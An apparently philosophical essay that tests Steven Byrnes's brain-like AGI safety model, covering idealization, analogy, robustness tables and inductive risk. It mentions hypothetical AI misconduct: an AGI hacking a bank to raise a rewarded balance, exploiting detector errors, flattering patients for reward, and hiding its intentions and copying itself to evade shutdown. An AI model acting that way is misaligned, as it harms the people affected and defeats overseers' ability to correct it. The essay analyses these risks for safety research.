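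After 100 days the drive has grown by about 1 per cent, which an experimenter would probably miss. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, it has doubled. These numbers are invented, and a real drive probably can't grow without limit, but the example shows why studies lasting a few weeks can't settle whether human drives stay fixed.

So the evidence doesn't establish that the model is a holistic distortion. The division works well for simple innate reactions over short periods. It is still an open question whether it works for an adult's motives, after the two subsystems have influenced each other for decades.

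### A verdict for each claim

No single label fits the whole model, so it is better to classify its claims separately.

| Claim | Best classification | Evidence that would change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch | Hypothesis | A newborn's cortex controls useful behaviour that it had no chance to learn |
| The cortex is useless at birth | Galilean idealization | Learning in the womb turns out to affect later motives too much to ignore |
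| The Steering Subsystem does little or no learning from scratch | Hypothesis | In trained mice, the brainstem still reflects a learned expectation when the cortex and striatum are silent |
| All motivation comes from innate drives | Hypothesis, and hard to test | An animal comes to value something without any contribution from the hypothalamus or brainstem |
| Different rewards explain why species want different things | Minimalist explanation | Animals with another species' reward circuits still grow up to want what their own species wants |
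| The cortex learns, by methods left unspecified | Abstraction | What an animal wants depends on which learning algorithm it has |
| The rule for computing rewards stays fixed while the cortex learns | Idealization, well supported only for simple reactions over short periods | Long experiments find that learning changes the rule substantially, or hardly at all |

The squirrel's reward for burying nuts is a separate case. The story is probably wrong about red squirrels, as Eibl-Eibesfeldt's experiment suggests, but it still shows how a reward could produce such a habit. That makes it closest to the Hawk–Dove game, a model of what is possible.

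These claims don't all depend on the first. If the cortex turned out to have an innate skill, such as recognizing faces, Byrnes would be wrong about learning from scratch, but rewards could still explain why squirrels and humans want different things. An innate desire in the cortex would be a much bigger problem for the model, because some motivation would then come from outside the Steering Subsystem. To establish this, experimenters would have to show that a newborn animal pursues something it has had no chance to learn about, that it stops when its cortex is silenced, and that no circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem supplies the reward.

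## How a model of the brain can support a conclusion about an artificial system

Even if every claim in Byrnes's model were true of the brain, we would need a further premise to conclude anything about an AGI. The earlier accounts of idealization concern inferences from a model to its target, such as a pendulum, a gas or the fish in the Adriatic. The target of Byrnes's model is the brain, but he wants conclusions about a machine that nobody has built. Correcting the model's errors about the brain, or comparing it with other models of the brain, would not supply the missing premise.

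When the conclusion is about a machine, F*, the truth that replaces the model's false assumptions, must be the truth about that machine. This changes which errors matter, because an assumption can be false of the brain but true of the machine, or the reverse. For example, a reward rule that never changes may idealize the hypothalamus but describe a computer program exactly.

### A scale model needs a conversion rule

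Engineers draw conclusions about ships they haven't built by towing small models through a tank of water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a ship doesn't necessarily have a hundred times the water resistance of its 1:100 model. Part of the resistance comes from making waves and part from friction, and the two grow with size at different rates.

In the nineteenth century, William Froude worked out how to predict a ship's resistance from a small model. If the model is a hundred times shorter than the ship, engineers tow it at a tenth of the ship's speed, because ten is the square root of a hundred. The model then makes waves of the same shape as the ship's, and the resistance from waves grows with the cube of the length. Engineers calculate the friction separately.

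Suppose a ship is 150 metres long, has 4,000 square metres of hull under water, and is meant to travel at 10 metres per second. Its model is 1.5 metres long and moves at 1 metre per second. If the model's total resistance is 1.20 newtons and a standard formula gives 0.86 newtons for friction, the remaining 0.34 newtons is due to waves.

| Source of resistance | Model | Multiply by | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
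| Waves | 0.34 N | 1,000,000 | 340,000 N |
| Friction | 0.86 N | about 340,000 | 291,000 N |
| Total | 1.20 N | about 530,000 | 631,000 N |

Multiplying the total by 100 would give about a five-thousandth of the right answer, and multiplying it by a million would give nearly twice the right answer. With the correct rule, it doesn't matter that the model is made of wax and has no engine. Froude also tested his method at full size by having one naval ship tow another, HMS Greyhound, and comparing the measured resistance with a model's.

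Biologists who study mice to learn about people often have a rule for converting one quantity but not another. To convert a mouse's dose of a drug into a roughly equivalent human dose, pharmacologists divide the milligrams per kilogram of body weight by about 12. They can't use this rule to predict whether the drug will have the same effects. Thalidomide caused severe limb defects in human babies but doesn't cause them in mice, because of small differences in the proteins it acts on.

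### How much an analogy can establish

Without a conversion rule, people often have to reason by analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse called the features two things are known to share the positive analogy, and their known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that one thing has and the other may or may not have. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, then suggested that lightning might also share its attraction to pointed metal.

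For the brain and a brain-like AGI, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Part of the analogy | Features |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | Both learn during their lifetime, have a reward function and plan using what they have learned |
| Negative | Evolution produced the brain's reward function, while programmers would write the AGI's; people could copy an AGI but can't copy a brain |
| Neutral | Many people care about others, and an AGI might or might not |

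Nobody can observe an AGI the way Franklin could observe lightning. Brain-like AGI has the features in the first row only because Byrnes defines it that way.

An analogy can be weak even when the two things it compares are alike in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

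Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally connected to the inferred feature, and that the two systems not differ in any essential respect. The philosopher Paul Bartha objects that what counts as essential depends on the argument. He instead requires a clear connection in the first system between the known similarities and the inferred one, and no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that would break this connection in the second system.

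Bartha thinks an argument that passes these tests makes its conclusion plausible enough to deserve investigation but doesn't confirm it, because confirmation takes new evidence and the similarities are usually known already. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine made mice curve their tails into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might relieve pain too. The analogy was a good reason to test the drug, and the tests showed he was right.

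Nappo (2022) argues in *Confirmation by analogy* that analogies that meet Hesse's criteria can raise the probability of a hypothesis. John Norton is sceptical of general schemes for judging analogies and thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the two systems. Bartha (2022) replies in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* that such schemes are compatible with Norton's view and help to identify what a good analogy requires.

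New experiments on the brain would at least supply new evidence, but it might not be about AGI. Physicists face a similar problem with black holes. Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that experiments on "dumb holes", laboratory systems described by the same equations as black holes, could help confirm that black holes emit radiation. Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich answer in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that this argument is circular because it assumes that the equations describe real black holes.

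An inference from the brain to AGI begs the question in the same way if it just assumes that the AGI will fit the model. But programmers can write a program to fit a model, which astronomers can't do with a black hole.

### Shared mechanism

The most direct argument from the brain to AGI has three premises: a cause has a certain effect in the brain, an AGI will have the same cause, and nothing else in the AGI will prevent the effect. Researchers who test drugs on animals reason this way. The argument works only if the model is right about that cause in the brain, but the model can be wrong about many other things.

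Suppose someone concludes that changing a learner's rewards will change what it comes to want. A mistake about which brain areas learn doesn't matter if the areas relevant to this conclusion do learn from rewards. But the conclusion would fail if people's desires came mostly from innate structure in the cortex.

The model can also be right about the brain and wrong about the AGI, because the cause may produce its effect only in combination with something the machine lacks. A mouse experiment can correctly show that thalidomide doesn't harm mouse embryos and still mislead doctors about people. Differences can also help the designer. Programmers can pause a network and look inside, whereas genes can't inspect an animal's brain and adjust it after birth. Anyone arguing from what genes can't do therefore has to show separately that programmers can't do it either.

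### Building the machine to fit the model

Engineers could instead use the model as a specification and build a machine that satisfies it. In McMullin's terms, programmers who gave an AGI one learning system and a separate, fixed reward function would be simplifying the world instead of the model. The machine would then have the clean division that the model describes, even if the brain does not.

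This argument has three premises: the engineers follow the specification, the machine works, and the conclusion follows from the specification whatever the engineers add to it. They will have to add a lot because Byrnes deliberately leaves out how the learning algorithms work, so a conclusion that holds for only one learning algorithm doesn't follow from his model alone.

Many errors about the brain become harmless under these conditions. For example, even if experience slowly changes the reward rule in a real hypothalamus, programmers can still write one that doesn't change. The dangerous errors are omissions of something needed for intelligence or for good motives. Engineers will probably notice if the model leaves out a part needed for intelligence, because the machine won't work. But if the missing part is needed only for kindness, the machine may be highly capable and match the specification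 while still being indifferent to people.

Some people think intelligence needs a body or hormones. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes doubts that a whole body is necessary, and points to the author and poet Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life. If a body matters, he says, programmers could provide a virtual or robotic one, and they could also simulate hormones. That answer is reasonable only if the programmers know what is missing.

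Building a machine to fit the model also guarantees only what the programmers control. They can write the reward function but not everything the AGI will learn from it. Byrnes compares them to parents, who can shape a child's surroundings for a while but not the world the adult later lives in. An AGI that keeps learning will continue to change after it leaves its first training environment. Even the reward function stays as specified only as long as nobody, including the AGI, rewrites it.

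### The brain as an existence proof

The brain can also show that something is possible. If brains belong to a certain class of designs, and some brains do a certain thing, then at least one design in that class can do it. To extend this to AGI, one also has to assume that a computer can reproduce whatever lets those brains do it.

Byrnes argues this way about intelligence. Over thousands of years, billions of people developed language, science and an economy worth about $100 trillion without help from any more intelligent being. He concludes that billions of brain-like AGIs could do the same. He also notes that these people wanted future outcomes, such as a finished bridge or a good harvest, but also had preferences about how to act. He therefore thinks a brain-like AGI might combine both kinds of preference, though he adds that researchers still have to work out how.

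Most false details in a model are harmless here, because what the brain does doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. This makes the argument more secure than one from the Hawk–Dove game, where the only example of what was possible was an imaginary population. But the argument fails if the model puts the brain in the wrong class. For example, if human kindness depends on an innate desire in the cortex, people are not evidence that a learner with no innate desires can become kind by responding to rewards from outside.

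A broader class makes this error less likely but the conclusion less useful. Birds were good evidence that something heavier than air could fly, but they didn't show that a machine with flapping wings would carry a person, or how to build an aeroplane. Similarly, kind people show that some learning systems can be kind, but cruel people have brains of the same general design. An existence proof doesn't establish how often the good result occurs or how hard it is to produce on purpose.

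### Is there a conversion rule for motives?

A designer who wants to predict what an AGI will care about needs something like Froude's method. One possible starting point, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is what Todd Davies and Stuart Russell called a determination rule. Under such a rule, certain features fix another feature, even if nobody knows how. If a used car's make, year, mileage, condition and a few other features determine its value to a buyer, then two cars that match on all of them have the same value, so someone who knows the value of one can infer the value of the other.

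One could propose a similar rule for motives:

what a system wants = F(learning algorithm, reward function, experience)

If an AGI had the same F, reward function and experience as a person, it would want what that person wants. But programmers will write its reward function, and its experience will be unlike anyone's. To estimate the price of a car with twice the mileage, a buyer needs to know how mileage affects price. Similarly, an AGI designer needs to know something about F itself.

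Reinforcement learning theory supplies a small part of F. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that programmers can make certain changes to a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching a door, and let Φ be a score for each position in the room. A programmer can add this bonus to every step:

bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

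The bonuses along any route to the door add up to Φ(door) − Φ(start). Every route gains the same amount, so the best route stays the best. But if the programmer rewards the robot for moving closer and doesn't deduct anything for moving away, the robot can collect bonuses forever by going back and forth.

The theorem covers only changes of this form, and it describes the best possible behaviour, which a real learner may never find. The difference between a person's innate drives and a programmer's code is unlikely to have that form. Byrnes says no one knows what code would keep a brain-like AGI from being indifferent to people.

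Without a conversion rule, nobody can calculate an AGI's motives from a person's. A conclusion about people can still apply to an AGI if it holds for every plausible version of F. For example, it may be safe to say that rewards will influence what the AGI wants, but not that rewarding it for helping people will make it as kind as a person with a similar drive.

### What if AGI is not brain-like?

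These arguments are informative about an AGI only to the extent that it resembles the brain. A shared mechanism has to be present in both, a specification matters only if somebody follows it, and an existence proof covers only designs in the brain's class. A designer's confidence in a conclusion should therefore depend on how likely such an AGI is. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the first AGI will be brain-like. If a conclusion has a 90 per cent chance of being true of a brain-like AGI and a 20 per cent chance of being true of any other kind, its overall chance is

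0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The main alternative is the large language model (LLM), the type of system behind current chatbots. In January 2026 Byrnes called LLMs and reinforcement learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes". He puts brain-like AGI with the reinforcement learning agents. It would choose actions, estimate how well things were going, and plan with a learned model of the world.

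One of his reasons concerns the source of an LLM's abilities. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text that people wrote, and developers then use its predictions as its output. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he claims that LLMs get their abilities almost entirely from this kind of imitation (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He thinks brains can't learn this way, because predicting what someone else will say means predicting sounds, while speaking requires commands to the throat muscles, and there is no simple way to turn the predicted sounds into those commands.

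Byrnes gives another reason in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). In his example, an LLM-like network watches a program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps, and programmers then freeze the network's weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. The network might copy the program's moves quite well, but to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks this is practically impossible. He expects that a community of geniuses sealed in a data centre for a hundred years would develop new sciences, but that LLMs with frozen weights would not, however much text they could process at once.

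Both reasons describe LLMs as people trained and used them in early 2026. A reader replied to the February essay that developers were increasingly relying on reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. The papers Byrnes cites to show that reinforcement learning plays a small role date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about systems trained later. The more an LLM's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less his first reason distinguishes it from a brain-like AGI.

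Weights don't have to stay frozen, either. In February 2026 the company Sakana released Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to an LLM's weights. Byrnes replied that this isn't what he means by continual learning, which includes building new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones. The distinction is fair, but he also says that his March argument doesn't cover LLMs whose weights keep changing. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that continual learning is a major obstacle.

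New achievements by LLMs weaken one of these two reasons more than the other. An LLM that proves a new theorem has gone beyond its training text, which is evidence against any claim that imitation limits a system to what people already know. The proof is weaker evidence against the March argument, which is about whether learning keeps accumulating for years without help. A better test of the March argument would be to cut a group of LLMs off from new human work for many months and see whether their later discoveries built on their earlier ones.

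Byrnes thinks his safety concerns apply whether LLMs keep relying on imitation and some other design reaches superintelligence, or someone modifies LLMs to pursue goals as reinforcement learning agents do. He expects the first. In the second case, his model of the brain would contribute much less to the argument, because nobody would have built the AGI to fit the model, and the evidence about how such agents pursue goals comes mainly from programmers who have trained them.

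An AGI developed from an LLM would also differ from every brain in that it began by imitating human writing. The same reader suggested that this might leave it with humanlike goals. Byrnes answered that the influence of imitation would fade as the system kept learning for the equivalent of centuries. If he is wrong, the difference is a critical disanalogy for conclusions about the system's motives.

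## Which AGI design conclusions survive the model's false details

Byrnes draws four conclusions that would matter to anyone designing a brain-like AGI:

- The AGI will have a reward function that its programmers write, and its motives will depend on it.
- Hard-coded parts of a mind can't refer directly to concepts that the mind has learned.
- General intelligence doesn't require social instincts, so an AGI will lack them unless someone builds them in.
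- An AGI should have two separate systems for processing what it senses.

These conclusions depend on different parts of his model, so a false detail may undermine one without affecting the others. We can find out which conclusions a false detail affects by changing the model's assumptions one at a time, as ecologists did with predator-prey models.

### A reward function that programmers write

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot", which programmers can fill with whatever they like. The AGI needs one because it would learn by reinforcement, as he thinks the brain does.

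His example is a reward for increasing the balance of a bank account. No animal has such a drive, but he bets that almost any machine learning researcher who had to build a money-making AI would write this reward. He expects it to work for a while and then fail badly once the AI is competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Forbidding tricks in general wouldn't help much, because he sees no principled difference between a clever solution the programmers didn't think of and a loophole in their instructions.

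Byrnes also makes a stronger claim, that the AGI's early training environment will hardly matter in the long run, because an AGI that keeps learning will settle into whatever habits suit its reward function and the real world. This requires later learning to erase nearly all early influences. People are doubtful evidence for that, since some keep a foreign accent for forty years. The weaker claim, that motives depend on the reward function, doesn't require early influences to disappear.

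### Hard-coded parts and learned concepts

This conclusion extends the argument that genes can't wire a reflex to a learned concept. Byrnes says in *Two subsystems* that we have to assume the Steering Subsystem has no information about debt or soy sauce unless we can explain how that information reaches it. This rules out a direct connection but allows an indirect one, such as a Thought Assessor.

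Programmers, unlike genes, can wait until a network has learned a concept, look for it, and attach a reward to what they find. Byrnes expects this to be hard. In *We need a field of reward function design*, he lists as a possible problem the task of working out which variables in an unlabelled world-model, if any, correspond to a human or to human values. He gives four reasons in the 2026 announcement not to rely on looking inside:

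- Some of what the AGI learns may resist description, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming.
- There may be millions of entries to examine.
- The entries will keep changing as the AGI learns.
- A company that keeps pausing its AGI to examine it may lose to one that doesn't.

These are reasons to think that direct reference would take a lot of resources and be unreliable, but it may still be possible. A commenter on Byrnes's chapter suggests starting with a trained model and pointing the steering part at concepts the model already has. Byrnes replies that he published his own version of this idea as a plan in 2023. So for machines, he should conclude only that a reward function can't point to a learned concept if programmers finish it before training. They might be able to make it do so by editing it afterwards.

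### Intelligence without social instincts

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three groups: what general intelligence needs (perhaps curiosity), everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, and things no animal has, such as a drive to fill a bank account. He puts nearly all social instincts, including sympathy, guilt, jealousy and the desire for status, in the second group.

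Byrnes's evidence comes from people with unusual social motives. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well. They understood language, mathematics, science and themselves, and they carried out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they can, he says, we would call it an AGI without hesitation. People with autism, people with schizophrenia, and SM, the woman without an amygdala, also have general intelligence despite very different social drives. He finds it very hard to believe that any aspect of social instincts is essential to general intelligence, and he guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

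This is good evidence that no particular social motive, such as guilt, is essential, but weaker evidence that a mind could do without all of them. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. Suppose that a child needs a strong reason to pay attention to people in order to learn language, and that either affection or a wish to dominate is enough. Then we could find intelligent people who lack one of these motives, but none who lack both.

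Byrnes partly allows for this. He thinks an AGI may need a drive to attend to human activity and speech, because curiosity alone might leave it studying the shapes of clouds forever. Such a drive is arguably a social instinct too, so his conclusion is better restricted to the motives that make people kind or fair. Sociopaths are the right people to study for those motives. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy that mostly made them better at faking it.

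The sociopaths Byrnes knew had also grown up among people with ordinary social motives, who taught them language and science. An AGI could learn both from human writing, so this doesn't undermine the conclusion about a single AGI. But nobody knows whether a society entirely of sociopaths would have invented science, so Byrnes can't simply combine his evidence from sociopaths with his argument that billions of AGIs could build a civilization because billions of people did.

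Byrnes's conclusion that an AGI won't be kind by default depends on both the claim that intelligence doesn't require kindness and a prediction about programmers. He expects them to copy the brain's learning algorithms, add curiosity and choose an obvious goal, because nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy and they can build an AGI without finding out. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he says understanding the brain well enough to build such an AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain.

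No discovery about the hypothalamus could confirm this prediction, and developers could make it false by working on social drives first, which Byrnes would like them to do. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats these drives as a possible starting point for making an AGI safe and asks what code would produce good motives.

### Two sensory processors

The brain processes taste and smell twice, as it does vision. Taste signals, for example, go to both the cortex and a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks each system does something the other can't. A fixed detector can trigger an innate reaction to heights or screaming, while a learned one can recognize the smell of a particular tree, for which no dedicated detector could have evolved. He says he would "absolutely" put both kinds of detector in an AGI.

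This conclusion is advice, so a designer could accept everything Byrnes says about mice and still reject it if a simpler design would work. For example, programmers could train one network to recognize faces, freeze it, and let both the reward function and the learner use its output. Some rewards don't need perception at all, since a chess program can use the rules to determine the result of a game. The advice makes most sense when the reward depends on something hard to define, such as whether a person is in pain, and the learner's own concepts keep changing, because a separate detector's signal doesn't change with them.

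Such a detector also has to be accurate if it determines the reward, because the AGI then has a reason to look for its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly reports a happy person in one scene out of 10,000. An AGI that can choose among a million scenes will have about 100 false positives available, and some may be easier to produce than a happy person. Byrnes points out that programmers can easily get a classifier that recognizes human speech, and that it needn't be perfect. That is true if the classifier only directs the AGI's attention.

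### Changing the assumptions

Suppose now that the real brain differs from Byrnes's model in one of four ways, and that a brain-like AGI copies the difference.

| Change to the model | Motives depend on a programmed reward function | No direct reference to learned concepts | No social instincts by default | Two sensory processors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some content of the cortex is innate | Weakens | Fails if it means "never", stands if it means "rarely" | Weakens | Weakens |
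| Steering circuits learn | Weakens | Stands for circuits that stay fixed | Stands | Stands |
| The boundary is graded or lies elsewhere | Stands | Weakens if graded | Weakens | Weakens |
| Learned content feeds into the reward | Stands, but the code alone predicts less | Stands | Stands | Stands |

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes calls the learning-from-scratch hypothesis central to how he thinks the brain works. Innate content in the cortex would contradict that hypothesis. It affects every column, but how much depends on the content. As with the model itself, an innate skill would not weaken the conclusion about rewards. An innate desire would weaken it, because the AGI's motives would then depend partly on the starting state of its learning part.

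An innate desire in the cortex would also weaken the conclusion about social instincts. If the human cortex contained some sympathy from birth, researchers who copied the cortex might copy the sympathy without knowing it. But they would be more likely to copy only the learning algorithm and start it from random settings, and then the AGI would lack sympathy, as Byrnes expects.

The conclusion about two processors weakens for a different reason. If genes could build a reliable detector in the cortex, they could attach a reflex to it there. An AGI that copied this arrangement would have less need for a separate system.

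If steering circuits learn, programmers who copy them write only the initial reward function and the rule for changing it. To keep the function fixed, they would have to depart from the brain's design. The conclusion about social instincts still stands, because Byrnes expects programmers to leave out the social circuits, so it doesn't matter whether those circuits can learn.

Moving the boundary matters most for social instincts. As SM's case suggests, a team that copied the learning side, including the amygdala, would copy some of the machinery for social emotions. The AGI might still lack the emotions, because it would have no hypothalamus signals for that machinery to predict.

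The last row is closest to what Byrnes already believes, since he accepts that learned predictions enter the calculation of reward. It limits what programmers can predict from their own code. Suppose that they write

reward = 2h − e

where h is the AGI's learned estimate of how much it has helped a patient and e is the effort it spent. One AGI has learned to judge help by the patient's later health, and another by the patient's thanks. Each can either persuade the patient to take a bitter medicine or flatter the patient, and each action takes one unit of effort.

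| Action | Gain in health | Thanks | Reward if h is health | Reward if h is thanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Flatter | 0 | 4 | −1 | 7 |

The two AGIs have the same code, but one persuades and the other flatters. The code still matters, because if the programmers replaced the 2 with a zero, both AGIs would prefer to do nothing. So motives depend on the reward function, as Byrnes says, but you can't tell from the code alone what the AGI will want.

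Feedback from learned content might produce sympathy by accident, but the sympathy probably wouldn't last. An AGI that had learned to predict its own damage might make the same prediction when it saw a person get hurt, and find the sight unpleasant. Under the learning rule from the example of the mouse and the hawk, a prediction that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.08 after the AGI sees five injuries without being damaged itself. The sympathy would persist only if something in the reward function maintained it.

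### One prewired concept

The table cell in which a conclusion both fails and stands would apply, for example, if neuroscientists discovered a patch of cortex that genes reserve for faces, with a fixed connection to a brainstem circuit that makes babies smile.

A defender of Byrnes could reply that the connection is no exception because an innate concept isn't a learned one, but this would make his conclusion true by definition. The patch might begin with a crude template, such as two dots above a line, and learn over the years to recognize hundreds of people in any light. What it represented would then be mostly learned, but genes would still have set its location, so a hard-coded circuit would be referring directly to a learned concept.

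That single case would refute the claim that direct reference never happens, but it would hardly affect the claim that it is rare. If an adult has 10,000 concepts, even a hundred exceptions would be only 1 per cent of them.

It also matters how the scientists found the exception. They would start with the concepts most likely to be prewired, such as faces, snakes and small numbers, because these mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. Finding one prewired concept among these is no reason to expect an innate concept of debt. If the scientists had instead tested 50 concepts at random and found one prewired, their best estimate of the share of prewired concepts would be 2 per cent, and they could be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below about 9 per cent.

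Even if prewired concepts are rare, they may include the ones a designer needs. For example, a programmer who wants an AGI never to mislead its supervisor may need the concepts of a supervisor, a belief and a falsehood. If 1 per cent of concepts have a fixed location, and these three are no more likely than others to have one, the chance that all three do is one in a million. If 10 per cent of concepts have one, the chance is one in a thousand. The real chances may be higher, because evolution had more reason to fix the location of some social concepts than of most others.

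A few prewired concepts could also help a learner acquire many more. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant has an innate detector for events where one thing makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the detector supplies examples from which the infant can learn what hands look like. If the infant also has an innate face detector and assumes that people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it can then learn to tell where someone is looking. The genes don't need to specify which neurons will represent gaze direction. Byrnes accepts this kind of indirect reference, but how much the infant can learn this way depends on which detectors or concepts it starts with.

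### What all four changes leave alone

As in any robustness analysis, surviving these changes is weak evidence if all the versions share a doubtful assumption. Every row of the table assumes that the brain learns by reinforcement and that the AGI will too. The conclusion about the reward function never fails in the table, but it depends heavily on that assumption. If the assumption has a 25 per cent chance of being false, and the conclusion fails whenever it is false, then testing more variations that share the assumption cannot raise our confidence in the conclusion above 75 per cent.

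All four changes also keep the assumption that an AGI's designer, like a genome, has to specify everything before learning begins. Programmers can also connect things after training, so dropping this assumption weakens the conclusions about reference and sensory processors more than most of the changes in the table do. The table doesn't show this because it varies only facts about the brain.

Byrnes's agreement with Jeff Hawkins about the brain doesn't add much support either, because Byrnes says Hawkins's writings helped push him towards his view. If Hawkins made a mistake about the cortex, Byrnes may have adopted it.

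### How much evidence is enough?

How much the remaining doubt matters depends on what someone will do with the conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of such a mistake inductive risk.

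Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people weigh the consequences. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who settles on a probability is accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct.

In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists face inductive risk well before they state a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which slides showed cancer. Counting the borderline cases as cancer raises the risk of needless regulation, while not counting them raises the risk of exposing people to a poison.

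The table of conclusions involves similar choices, such as whether an innate desire in the cortex would weaken the conclusion about rewards or refute it. A designer may keep relying on the conclusion if the entry is "weakens" but stop working on reward functions if it is "fails".

### Warnings and reassurances

A warning needs less support from a model than a reassurance does. To warn that a design could produce an AGI that doesn't care about people, it is enough to find one realistic way for this to happen. To say that the design is safe, one has to show that there is no such way, including any that involves details the model leaves out. If a model omits 20 details and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is

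0.97^20 = 0.54

Byrnes and Hawkins have much the same model of the brain but disagree about whether it gives us reason to worry about AGI. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a cortex, like a map, has no goals of its own, that greed and other dangerous drives come from older parts of the brain, and that he is trying to copy only the cortex. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to use a cortex by itself. He argues that an AGI will also need something that does the job of the Steering Subsystem, and that the AGI's safety will depend on what that something is. Hawkins could be right about the cortex and still be wrong that there is nothing to worry about, because he gives little thought to the Steering Subsystem.

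A commenter on Byrnes's chapter suggests that if a cortex alone would be safe, perhaps people should build roughly that and direct it with text prompts. They would then be building the machine to fit Hawkins's argument, but they would still have to show that its training had not given it goals.

Details the model omits can also prevent a disaster, so a warning isn't automatically sound. The warning that an AGI could turn out indifferent to people holds in every row of the table. But Byrnes makes the stronger claim that we should expect indifference by default. That forecast needs evidence about how likely indifference is and about what programmers will do.

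A mistaken reassurance is more harmful when nobody can correct it. Programmers who don't like what an agent does can turn it off, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it works well today. He expects it to fail once an AI plans well enough to anticipate being shut down, because it could then hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere. If he is right, the kind of mistake that now wastes a week's work could become irreversible.

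An example with invented numbers shows how potential losses affect the evidence we need. Suppose an accident would mean a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would mean a loss of 2 units but halve the chance of an accident. If p is the chance of an accident without the precaution, the expected loss is 100p without it and 2 + 50p with it.

| Chance of an accident (p) | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it |
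| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 |

The precaution is worth taking whenever p is above 4 per cent, so a developer can have good reason to act on a warning that is probably false. To skip the precaution, the developer should be at least 96 per cent sure that there would be no accident, or 99.6 per cent sure if an accident would do 1,000 units of harm.

Byrnes reasons similarly. He objects to people who won't prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9 per cent sure it will happen. Early in the Covid pandemic, he recalls, some politicians stockpiled ventilators that nobody ended up using, and the public mocked them for wasting money. He thinks the politicians chose sensibly given what they knew, because the ventilators cost little compared with the good they might have done.

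### When a warning misdirects effort

The calculation leaves out other uses of the 2 units. Suppose that spending the same amount on another danger, such as the misuse of chatbots, would reduce expected losses by 8 units. Precautions for a brain-like AGI save 50p, so they are the better choice only if p is above 16 per cent. At 10 per cent, they would be worth funding only if the developer could also fund the work on the other danger.

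When people say that one danger distracts from another, Byrnes answers, "Why not both?" That answer suits a whole society, which can study several dangers at once, better than a researcher choosing what to work on for the next five years. Byrnes lists eight open problems for such researchers in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his series. Some of that work may be of little use if the first AGI turns out not to be brain-like.

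A warning can also lead designers to make harmful choices. If they hear that an AGI will lack social instincts, they might try to copy the human ones, which include jealousy and the desire for status as well as sympathy. An AGI with all of these could be more dangerous than one that didn't care about status. If they hear that everything depends on the reward function, they might neglect the starting state of the learning part, which would matter a great deal if the first row of the table is right.

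Developers can reduce this risk by testing a warning with small experiments before they work on it for years. For example, they could train small reinforcement learning agents with the same reward function but different starting states, and see whether the agents still pursue different things after long training. If they do, designers have to get more than the reward function right. If they don't, the result somewhat supports Byrnes, but only for agents of roughly that size and kind.
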